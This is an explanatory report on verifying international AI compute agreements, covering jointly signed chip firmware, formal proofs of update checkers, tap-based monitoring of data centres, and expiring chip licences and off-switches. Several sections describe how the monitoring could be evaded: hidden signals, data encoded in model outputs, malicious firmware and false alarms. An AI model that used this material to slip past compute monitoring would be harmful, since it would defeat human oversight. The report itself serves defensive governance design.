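if the device installs m, then |{a in A : S contains a valid signature by a on m}| ≥ k, and version(m) > v

The vertical bars mean the number of members in the set. Petrie and Aarne's Algorithm 1 collects the names of approvers whose signatures pass, and a proof that it meets the first condition follows the program step by step:

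1. At the start the set of names is empty, so it is true that every name in the set belongs to an approver who validly signed m.
2. Each new signature either leaves the set unchanged or adds a name after the signature has passed the check. The statement in step 1 therefore remains true however many signatures arrive.
3. A set can contain each name only once. When it has k names, k different approvers have signed.

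Algorithm 1 doesn't check versions, so the full program also has to compare version(m) with v and stop if it is not higher.

If a programmer had counted valid signatures instead of collecting signers' names, a test with signatures from A, B and C would still pass. But the proof would fail at step 3, because three copies of A's signature would also bring the count to three.

People usually write such proofs for a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, which checks every step. The proof assistant cannot tell whether the specification is the one that people wanted, and the specification above has several gaps:

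- A device that never installs anything meets it perfectly. The approvers also need the converse, that the device does install a newer image with k valid signatures.
- It counts names, so the list must not contain the same public key under two names.
- It must apply to the bytes that the device stores. If the program checks a file in outside memory and then reads it again to install it, an attacker could swap the file in between.
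- It covers only this route into the firmware's memory. The kernel has to prevent every other component from writing there.

### What the proof takes for granted

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment among the things people may still have to trust after a proof.

The proof for the update checker also assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two images with the same hash. Mathematicians have not proved this for the signature schemes and hash functions in use. The proof further assumes that the approvers have kept their signing keys safe, since anyone who stole four keys could satisfy a 4-of-5 specification.

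The code that checks a signature needs its own proof, and such proofs can have gaps. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* criticised the company Cryspen over a bug in its verified library, which includes ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. The bug was in a lower layer that gives the library access to special processor instructions, and made the library produce wrong results. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

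Proofs about source code normally assume that the compiler translates it correctly. One solution is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct, such as CompCert for the C language, which took about three person-years according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Another is to prove properties of the finished binary, as Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. That proof covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. A binary-level proof would suit treaty approvers because it applies to the exact file they sign, so a compromised compiler could not make that file violate the proved property.

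The proof depends on a mathematical model of the processor. If a voltage glitch makes the real chip skip the comparison with k, the chip no longer behaves like the model. Sensors, repeated checks and a sealed enclosure have to protect against such glitches.

Even the proof assistant's own software can fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random data to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. This exposed a bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The bug was a buffer overflow, an error that writes data outside its allotted memory. The proof relied on the assumption that the runtime worked.

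### Verified kernels, boot code and security modules

The original proof of seL4, the best-known verified kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At the same rate, an update checker of 2,000 lines would take nearly five person-years. Treaty parties could easily do that once, but repeating even part of the work for every release would be slow.

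The company Proofcraft (2026) maintains and extends these proofs. In August 2026 it completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents an application from learning information without permission. Together with earlier proofs, this shows that the kernel isolates applications from one another, as the inventory above requires. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, but other states do not have to trust Britain, because seL4 and its proofs are public and anyone can run the checker.

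Each proof applies to a particular configuration. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished proving the correctness, on RISC-V, of a version of seL4 for systems that run critical and less critical tasks on the same processor. It still had to adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm. The seL4 proofs also assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct. The proofs do not rule out timing leaks, which would matter to a prover whose secret model shares a device with code that a rival helped to write.

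Some smaller security firmware has also been formally verified. In 2021 researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, published DICE*, an implementation of the measured-boot standard that ties a device's keys to its code. They proved it functionally correct, free of memory errors and resistant to timing attacks. It ran on an ordinary microcontroller with little or no effect on code size or start-up time.

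Parfait, a 2024 project from MIT and New York University, verified four hardware security modules, devices that store keys and sign with them. Each ran on a small processor, either PicoRV32 or Ibex, which OpenTitan also uses. One module had 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, and the researchers proved that it leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification permits. Rival states could read that specification in an afternoon. An approver's signing device does a similar job, so it is a good candidate for this method.

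There is less evidence for complete commercial chips. Caliptra's developers wrote its ROM and firmware in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and NCC Group reviewed the code by hand. Neither step proves that the update check is correct. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on NVIDIA's GPU microcontrollers "appears to be formally verified", and NVIDIA has adopted SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification, for some of its security firmware. But most of the code is closed, so a foreign government cannot run the proof checker itself or find out exactly what NVIDIA proved.

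### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random data to a library and check for crashes. It proved that 239 of these tests would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

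The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used parser.

Google DeepMind applied a similar method to the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that generated 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of Signal's protocol in machine code. In a separate test, reported by Schock (2026) in *AlphaProof Code*, DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both times that the copy was insecure.

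| Project | What the proof covers | Effort | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years | Hardware, start-up code and some assembly code |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | A few weeks | Multithreading, dynamic linking, other uses of the libraries |
| AlphaProof Code | A test program for one-to-one Signal messaging | Four weeks | The rest of Signal's library |

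These figures are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof describes everything the kernel should do, whereas the Anthropic proofs mostly show that programs do not crash. The 64-bit operation counter would pass a no-crash proof even though it can return to zero, because that is normal behaviour for such a number. A counter that skipped every second operation would pass too. A treaty device needs the stronger kind of proof, showing that the stored count always equals the number of operations the interlock observed. AI can write some proofs of this kind, since Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the zlib format.

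Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them. Each state could run the checker on its own computers, and could use independently written checkers to protect against a bug in one of them. This makes a proof more useful to rival states than an AI's opinion that the code looks safe, which they could not check.

People still have to read the specification, the model of the processor and the list of assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that these have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. In the Signal project, these three texts came to about 26,000 lines, which is only 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's original code. The processor model could be reused for many programs on the same type of chip, so the approvers would not have to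 review it again for each update.

A saboteur would then try to weaken the specification instead of the program. Replacing "k distinct approvers" with "k valid signatures" would change only a few words, and a program could still be proved to meet the weaker specification. Approvers can test a specification as well as read it. A verified interpreter that Claude wrote for part of the Python language matched the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the mismatches were known edge cases. For an update checker, testers could give the specification repeated signatures, old versions and duplicate keys, and confirm that it rejects them all.

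Updates could also carry their own proofs. Tacchella and colleagues built a prototype that extends SUIT to support this. The device first checks a list of the update's components for known vulnerabilities, then checks each proof, and rejects the update if any check fails. The proofs can show that security settings are still correct, or that the update's control flow (the possible order in which instructions run) matches an approved version. A looser option allows new control-flow paths but protects the old ones.

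These checks would stop some attacks that k signatures would not. They might not catch the 64-bit counter, because storing a number in fewer bytes does not necessarily change the order of instructions. Small devices can have a trusted server check proofs for them, but in a treaty, whoever ran that server could approve a bad proof. The guarantee processor should therefore check proofs itself.

### Open source and its critics

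Rival states need access to the source code to rebuild it, review it or repeat proofs about it. Chip makers rarely publish their source code, partly to protect trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing only the guarantee processor's design and code, which can reveal nothing about how the accelerator achieves its speed.

Critics reply that publishing code does not ensure that anyone will find its flaws. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, was open source, and security firms had audited it. Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* recounts that OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug still went unnoticed for two years. The bug let anyone on the internet read a server's memory, 64 kilobytes at a time, including private keys and passwords.

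Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted the xz backdoor of 2024, after contributing useful work to the compression tool for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Freund could trace the delay partly because the code was public, but no routine review had caught the backdoor. A state could spend longer than two years gaining the trust of a treaty project, and its programmers might be official members of the team from the start.

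AI has made it much easier to search for flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726. By 22 May 2026, only 97 fixes had reached the projects. The number of flaws that had survived in public code supports the critics. The results also show that reviewers can now find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them.

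Attackers can run the same searches, so publishing treaty firmware with known, unfixed flaws would be dangerous. The approvers could publish the firmware well before installation and fix the flaws that the searches find. Keeping the firmware secret would offer limited protection, because a hostile state can take devices apart in its own data centres. Google's researchers found the flaw in AMD's microcode check even though AMD had not published the microcode's source.

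Openness is therefore most useful if the treaty also funds people to read the code. Each approver could employ its own reviewers, and two reviewers from different states would have to accept every change. The approvers could also test the reviewers by planting known flaws, such as a 64-bit counter, in a test copy of the code and counting how many each team finds.

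## Designs that avoid a shared firmware signer

Rival states could each bring their own programmable device, sign its firmware themselves and compare results, rather than share one device. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, describes such a design and recommends that researchers give low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust. Nobody has yet built the design, which one supporter has nicknamed the Glass Perimeter because the two sides' electronics connect only through optical fibre.

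Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in it, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. A firmware update could not repair such a chip, no matter how many states signed it.

### Trusted electronics for nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same problem since the late 1980s. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is genuine, but would also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host country has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that it has no hidden switch that lets a fake pass.

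*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews attempts to build trusted measurement systems. Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing CIVET, one of the first, in the late 1980s. A later American system ran Windows XP, which is far too large for inspectors to check line by line. Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007 and built two prototypes, the second with a simple 8-bit processor and published software.

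The closest precedent for a jointly trusted device is AVNG, which came out of the 1996–2002 Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Behind its barrier, AVNG checked the presence, isotopic composition and mass of plutonium, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Smith's *AVNG* records that all three parties worked on the initial design. The United States then paid for the device, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it and demonstrated it in 2009.

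Kütt and Glaser conclude that there has never been an information barrier that a host was willing to use on secret objects and that also gave inspectors confidence in its answer. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Their information barrier, built at Princeton, uses an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them. The processor's designers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later.

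The Princeton device sorts radiation into twelve energy bands and compares each measured count, M, with the count from a genuine object, T:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the twelve bands

If a band should contain 400 counts, a measurement of 420 adds 1 to the score and a measurement of 500 adds 25. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, taking two to three minutes each time, and the scores clearly separated the two. They did not test real warheads, and inspectors would still need to confirm that the processor was a genuine 6502.

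Old processors are too slow to monitor an AI data centre. The Apple IIe can record at most 20,000 radiation events a second, while a common data-centre link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second. Other nuclear researchers have avoided digital processors altogether. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to show that two objects were identical without revealing their design. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a proof of concept from separate analogue parts.

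This record supports Cankaya's caution but does not prove a shared processor is impossible. Political changes ended the Trilateral Initiative, and its device was still demonstrated. But guarantee processors would be much more complex than an information barrier, and states would need to trust many thousands of them.

### One request through the MIRI design

In the MIRI design, the only parts that both sides have to trust are ones without logic, such as optical splitters, which divide the light from one fibre between two others. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope.

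The verifier's network taps sit on the links between the prover's AI servers and the outside world. Each tap copies the traffic and hashes it with a fixed circuit that runs no software. The steps below follow an AI model's answer, represented by the number 773, using the toy hash from earlier examples.

1. A user's request enters the data centre and the answer, 773, leaves. The tap cannot tell an answer from any other traffic. It cuts everything into groups of packets and hashes each group, which gives 326 for this one.
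2. The tap sends 326 towards the verifier without a timestamp, whose last digits could carry hidden data. Both sides note when the hash arrives.
3. The hash passes through the prover's gateway, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any message hidden in the light's timing or wavelength. Splitters show the prover what the tap sent, and show the verifier's tap what the gateway forwarded.
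4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic, confirms 326, and stores 773 with a note of the request it answered.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks 326 at random and sends a challenge through a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The prover supplies 773, the original request, the model, and details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the software version and how many requests the server processed together.
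7. At least three computers receive identical copies. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks that 773 hashes to 326, runs the model again, and looks for forbidden uses.
8. If all the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room and both sides see it. For a lawful request, the verdict need contain only the hash.

If the prover had supplied an altered answer, 776, its hash would have been 985 and the prover would have failed the challenge. If the hash matched but rerunning the model gave a different answer, the prover might have lied about the calculation, or something might have broken. If the computers disagreed, nothing would leave the room and an investigation would begin.

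Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully check. Cankaya therefore has a small, trusted computer control ordinary AI accelerators. The computer sends them the request but withholds the claimed answer, so an accelerator with malicious firmware cannot copy it. NVIDIA could keep signing the accelerators' firmware without needing both states' trust.

The prover could also hide data in parts of network messages that senders may fill as they like, such as connection numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes overwriting these with random numbers that both sides generate. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines them bit by bit using XOR, so neither side can control the result. For example, if the prover chose 0110 and the verifier 1010, the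 result is 1100. Both sides can watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the device used the result.

### What a malicious update can do

Cankaya does not discuss firmware signing, but the design lets each state sign firmware for the devices it relies on without its rival's approval. If a state signs a malicious update, the other side's devices should give different results.

| Device with malicious firmware | What its signer might want | Result |
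|---|---|---|
| Verifier's tap | To send out secrets in place of hashes | The prover's own hashes do not match |
| Prover's gateway | To change or drop hashes | The verifier's tap sees the difference |
| Verifier's computer in the sealed room | To leak secrets or accuse the prover falsely | The other computers disagree, so nothing leaves |
| Prover's computer in the sealed room | To clear a forbidden workload | The other computers disagree, and an investigation begins |

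In the earlier example, an update that skipped every second operation produced a false report with valid signatures. In this design, the prover could install such an update only on its own computer, and the verifier's computer would still find the full count. Someone could also replace the configuration of a tap built from an FPGA, but the prover would check every hash the tap produced.

The prover's gateway should hold each hash until the prover has confirmed it through this comparison. Otherwise, a malicious tap could send 32 bytes of a secret file in place of a 256-bit hash, and the prover would discover the substitution only after the data had left.

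Even a blocked result can leak information, because the verifier's computer could be designed to disagree when a secret bit is 1 and agree when it is 0. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if it is exceeded. The three computers also need different hardware and software from independent suppliers, because one attack on a shared flaw could make them all produce the same false verdict.

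### Both sides still sign the analysis programs

The computers in the sealed room need new programs as AI models and treaty rules change. Cankaya mentions, in a single sentence, a simple circuit that checks whether both the prover and the verifier have signed a program before anything uses it. This 2-of-2 rule again requires joint approval, but for the programs that examine evidence instead of the firmware on every device.

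Both signatures are necessary because comparing results does not reveal a flaw in a program that every computer runs. The prover must check that the program leaks no secrets through its verdict, and the verifier must check that it does not miss violations. A 2015 programming contest sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, showed how hard such checks can be. Contestants wrote innocent-looking code that compared radiation measurements but let some fakes pass. The winning program used the same name for two number formats in different files, so one part misread data from another.

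The parties would therefore still have to review the source and rebuild the binary. Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that comparing a program with an approved copy can be almost free of error, but checking that it does everything the parties agreed on, and nothing else, leaves room for doubt. Many of the tools for checking what a program does do not exist yet.

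A bad analysis program would do less lasting damage than bad firmware in a guarantee processor. The prover must keep the original traffic, so the parties could correct the program and run it on that traffic again. But an operation counter that skipped half the operations would leave no record of them. If the parties could not agree on a new analysis program, they could keep using the old one without shutting down any chips, although the prover could veto a program that detected more violations.

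### Taps compared with guarantee processors

Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues choose a shared processor, although it is harder, partly because it can stop a forbidden workload. They rely on its open design and on chip scans so that both sides can trust it.

| | Taps and separate computers | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Target: under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | 10–40 person-years to design the processor, plus manufacturing |
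| Time to deploy | Target: weeks or months, on existing chips | Years, for new chips with the full design |
| Physical guarding | The building, its cables and its visitors, continuously | A tamper-proof enclosure for each device |
| A false alarm | Starts an investigation | May stop lawful work or destroy a chip |
| A forbidden workload | Inspectors may discover it later | The device blocks it |
| A state that leaves the agreement | Keeps its working chips | May lose the use of its chips |
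| Chips at a secret site | Outside the system | Still carry their limits |

**Cost and time.** Cankaya's figures are goals, not estimates, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storage. In their worst case, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs sends out 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more cautious about a full system. It estimates that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes also requires a data centre that both sides have verified.

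The verifier's devices would sit in the prover's building, where the prover would have years to tamper with them. Brotz recommends treating equipment as the property of whoever last had sole control of it, even if it came from an ordinary shop. By that standard, a tap left alone with the prover for one night would count as the prover's. Cankaya therefore proposes continuously monitoring visitors and cables, and using sensors to detect radio and sound signals that could bypass the taps.

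Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden signals below a kilobit a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text would take 24 seconds. A prover could still secretly use its chips for work with short outputs, unless the verifier also accounted for how the chips spent their time.

The answers themselves could carry far more hidden data. If inspectors cannot reproduce a model's output exactly, they have to tolerate small differences, and the prover can encode a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

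Exact replay would close this gap. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, objected that exact replay would require control over every piece of software in the data centre. Cankaya replied that most software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing new ones after training, so the design is least ready for a cap on training runs, the rule in the earlier example.

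**False alarms.** A check could fail because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a day, 0.03% of the work breaks the rules, and harmless faults cause 0.1% of the checks to fail. They would get about three genuine alarms and ten false ones each day. Commenters warned that a prover could hide violations among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

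Taps can report but cannot enforce limits. A state that abandoned the agreement could disconnect them and keep using every chip. Its rivals would notice when the hashes stopped, but would have to respond with sanctions or other pressure. A flexHEG device could keep enforcing its limits if its enclosure resisted tampering and its signers had not approved a malicious update.

Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, which would allow separate signers for enforcement on the chip. If each bloc signed firmware only for its own processor, neither could remove the limits alone, because the device locks when the processors' outputs differ. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by signing an update that made the outputs always differ.

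## Firmware that expires and licences to operate

A signed update has no effect on a device until someone installs it. If five states sign stricter firmware, a chip whose owner ignores the update could follow the old rules for years. Rollback protection does not help until the owner has installed the newer version.

An agreement that relies on reporting can tolerate this, because the attestation identifies the firmware. One state might still delay until its rivals have installed the stricter rules, and Aarne and Petrie point out that it would then be the only one able to break them. Enforcement cannot depend on voluntary installation, because the owners with the most reason to break a new rule would never install it.

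To solve this, the chip has to stop by default unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a handle. Petrie and colleagues explain that if the approvers sent a command to stop instead, the owner could block it, because the owner controls what information reaches the device.

### Update lifetimes and licences

The first way to do this is to give each firmware version a limited lifetime. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update specifies its lifetime, and a clock in the device measures it. The device locks down if the owner has not installed a newer version before the current one expires. Early versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could replace faulty ones quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

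The second way is to require a licence, a small signed file that permits a chip to run for a limited time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should also name a minimum firmware version. Once the approvers had released version 8, for example, new licences would require it, and a chip running version 7 could not use them.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple licence system that some existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update. Each licence contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The allowance in Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. After secure boot, the chip works as follows:

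1. It looks in its memory for a licence with its own identity and a higher number than any it has used before.
2. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key.
3. It records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it performs no more computations.

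The record in step 3 has to be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last 25 years with quarterly licences but less than two years with weekly ones.

In this design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so whoever signs the firmware can replace that key or remove the licence check.

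Licence terms can also vary from chip to chip, whereas a firmware lifetime normally applies to all chips. Aarne and Petrie see this as a way to deal with chips that a state says it has lost, since the authority could stop licensing them. The same power would let the authority single out a company or a country.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes measuring the allowance in operations, so that a large training run would need fresh approval. But an allowance for each chip does not limit the size of a run unless the authority also knows how many chips are taking part. If each chip were allowed 2 × 10²¹ operations, 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ in total before stopping, and 100,000 chips could perform twice that.

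### The longest delay before a new rule binds

Suppose that licences last 90 days and that an operator renews just before the rules change.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator loads a licence that requires version 7 or later |
| 1 | The approvers sign version 8, which contains a stricter limit, and new licences start to require it |
| 1–90 | The chip keeps running version 7 |
| 90 | The licence runs out and the chip halts |
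| After 90 | The chip can run again only with version 8 and a new licence |

The operator has avoided the new limit for 89 days, and the longest possible delay is just under 90. The 74-day training run in the earlier example could start on day 1 and finish with 15 days to spare.

If operators' renewal dates fell evenly across the 90-day licence period, the average delay before a stricter rule applied would be 45 days. But operators who expected the rule would try to renew shortly before the approvers signed it. Some might also hold spare licences in case deliveries failed, and each spare would add another 90 days. With licences of length T and s spares, the delay can reach (s + 1) × T.

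A firmware version with a fixed expiry date would force every device to update by the same day. Alternatively, version 8 could include a start date for the new limit that falls after the last old licence expires. Nobody would then gain by updating late, but everyone could use the old limit until that date.

Weekly licences would cut the longest delay to seven days. A site with 100,000 chips would then need 5.2 million licences a year instead of 400,000, and even a short interruption in licence deliveries could stop its work.

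**Saving up unused time.** These delays require a real-time clock that keeps running while the rest of the chip is off. A cycle counter avoids that requirement, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip unused to save its allowance. For example, an operator that received four 90-day allowances in a year and ran the chip a third of the time would have 240 days of full use left, and could run the chip for that long under the old rules after the approvers had tightened the limit.

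In Petrie's 2024 design, switching off the chip erases whatever remains on the meter, but the owner can still stockpile unopened licences. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. An expiry date in each licence would also work, but only if the chip had a trustworthy clock.

**Air-gapped sites.** A chip can check a licence without an internet connection. Its owner could email a list of chip identities to the regulator, then carry the licences into the data centre on a drive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also describes renewal by physical delivery. For more frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a one-way link that lets licences into the site but lets no data out.

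### When approvers refuse to sign

When firmware expires and every new version needs all the approvers' signatures, any one approver can block an update by refusing to sign. If negotiations fail, every device locks down when the current version expires, so an approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie consider this particularly dangerous if the approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

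This is why the design lets a smaller number of approvers extend the current version, so that the chips keep working while the parties negotiate.

The difficulty is in choosing that number. Suppose that any e of the n approvers can extend the current version. A group of e colluding approvers can then keep old firmware alive even if all the others want it to lapse. Blocking an extension takes n − e + 1 refusals, by the same count as for updates. The two numbers always have the same sum:

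e + (n − e + 1) = n + 1

Making it harder to keep old firmware alive therefore makes it equally easier to shut everything down.

| Approvers, n | Signatures needed to extend, e | Colluders who can keep old firmware alive | Refusals that block an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
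| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If new versions need everyone's signature, e also determines which side has more leverage in a dispute. Suppose that two of five approvers oppose a stricter limit. If e is 2, they can extend the old version indefinitely. If e is 3, they need help from one of the three supporters. The supporters can refuse, but only if they are willing to let all the chips stop, including their own.

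With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can make demands of the third. Five approvers under the same rule can withstand two colluders of either kind, if the approvers are independent. A low e also makes it easier to sign a secret extension, although a public log could expose it.

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the power to block extensions. A group of states could use it to insist on a fair share of AI's benefits or on greater safety. Since advanced AI could affect all of humanity, one could argue that its development should continue only with the consent of all major parties. This is easier to accept for chips that develop new models than for chips that run critical services.

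### Off-switches built into the chip

Someone with physical access might disable the few checks that a firmware licence depends on. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each chip. Each block disables a small but essential function, such as part of the addition logic, when the allowance reaches zero. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. However, Ansari notes that scattered circuits are harder to enclose.

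The public key for checking licences is part of the circuit, so a malicious firmware update cannot replace it. The treaty's parties could not replace it either if a state joined or left the group that issues licences. A threshold signature would suit this case, because the group could change its members while keeping the same public key.

To prevent reuse, each block generates a random nonce and accepts only a licence made for that nonce. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day for each block, or two billion a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. People could not approve these individually, so the signing machines would have to work automatically. This would give attackers more opportunities to reach the machines than if the keys were used only in occasional ceremonies.

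An incoming data diode would not be enough for this design, because the nonces have to leave the site. At 16 bytes per nonce, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would send out 1.6 megabytes of random numbers at every renewal. Malicious firmware that handled the nonces could try to hide stolen data among them.

### Forcing a compromised device to update

Researchers have also tried to guarantee that small internet-connected devices install updates even after an attacker has taken control of their firmware. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber et al.) presents one such system, CIDER. A timer resets the device unless it regularly receives a signed "deferral ticket" from the owner's server. After a reset, a small protected program runs before the main firmware. If the server no longer approves of that firmware, the program downloads and installs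 a replacement.

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three commercial boards and found that it hardly affected normal performance. The separate timer chip cost less than $3. However, they assume that attackers have no physical access and cannot block the network for long, whereas a prover has physical access to the devices in its own data centre and can keep the network blocked. CIDER protects owners who want the update, but a treaty may have to bind an owner who doesn't. The timer can still stop that owner's device, but it can't make the owner deliver the new firmware.

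*The Lazarus Effect* describes a successor that runs the timer in a protected part of an Arm processor. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that neither system guarantees recovery. Attackers could make a device unavailable by manipulating its tickets, and a flaw in the trusted firmware could let them block recovery. The paper's redesign adds a minimal mode that keeps basic functions running during an attack. Under a network attack, this raised availability from 1.66% to 99.95%, counting time in the minimal mode. A treaty device that fell back to simple baseline rules would similarly remain useful if its licences failed to arrive.

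These systems must restart the device to regain control. In *Keystone Availability*, Peredy (2025) avoids the restart on RISC-V processors with a timer that interrupts the operating system and gives an isolated update program time to run. The prototype replaced another program, but only on an emulated device. Peredy tried to move it to a real board but gave up because of compatibility problems.

### The kill-switch objection

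Critics can fairly call an expiring licence a remote kill switch. Petrie and colleagues write that a licence requirement for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch", and China's regulator raised the same fear about the H20. A buyer would have to worry about accidents and sabotage as well as political pressure. Petrie warns that chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Licences should also last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore a broken connection or arrange a physical delivery.

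Such mechanisms are nevertheless common in proposals for AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Three include firmware-based licences and four include kill switches, but only one includes both. The paper also describes a simpler way to stop chips, which is to gather them in monitored facilities and cut the power. That would avoid putting an off-switch in the chip, but someone would need physical control of each site.

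Aarne and Petrie's main reply is that a licence could require a signature from only one of several major states. No single government could then shut down another country's chips, because all the licensing states would have to refuse to sign. This would reassure China, for example, if it were one of those states.

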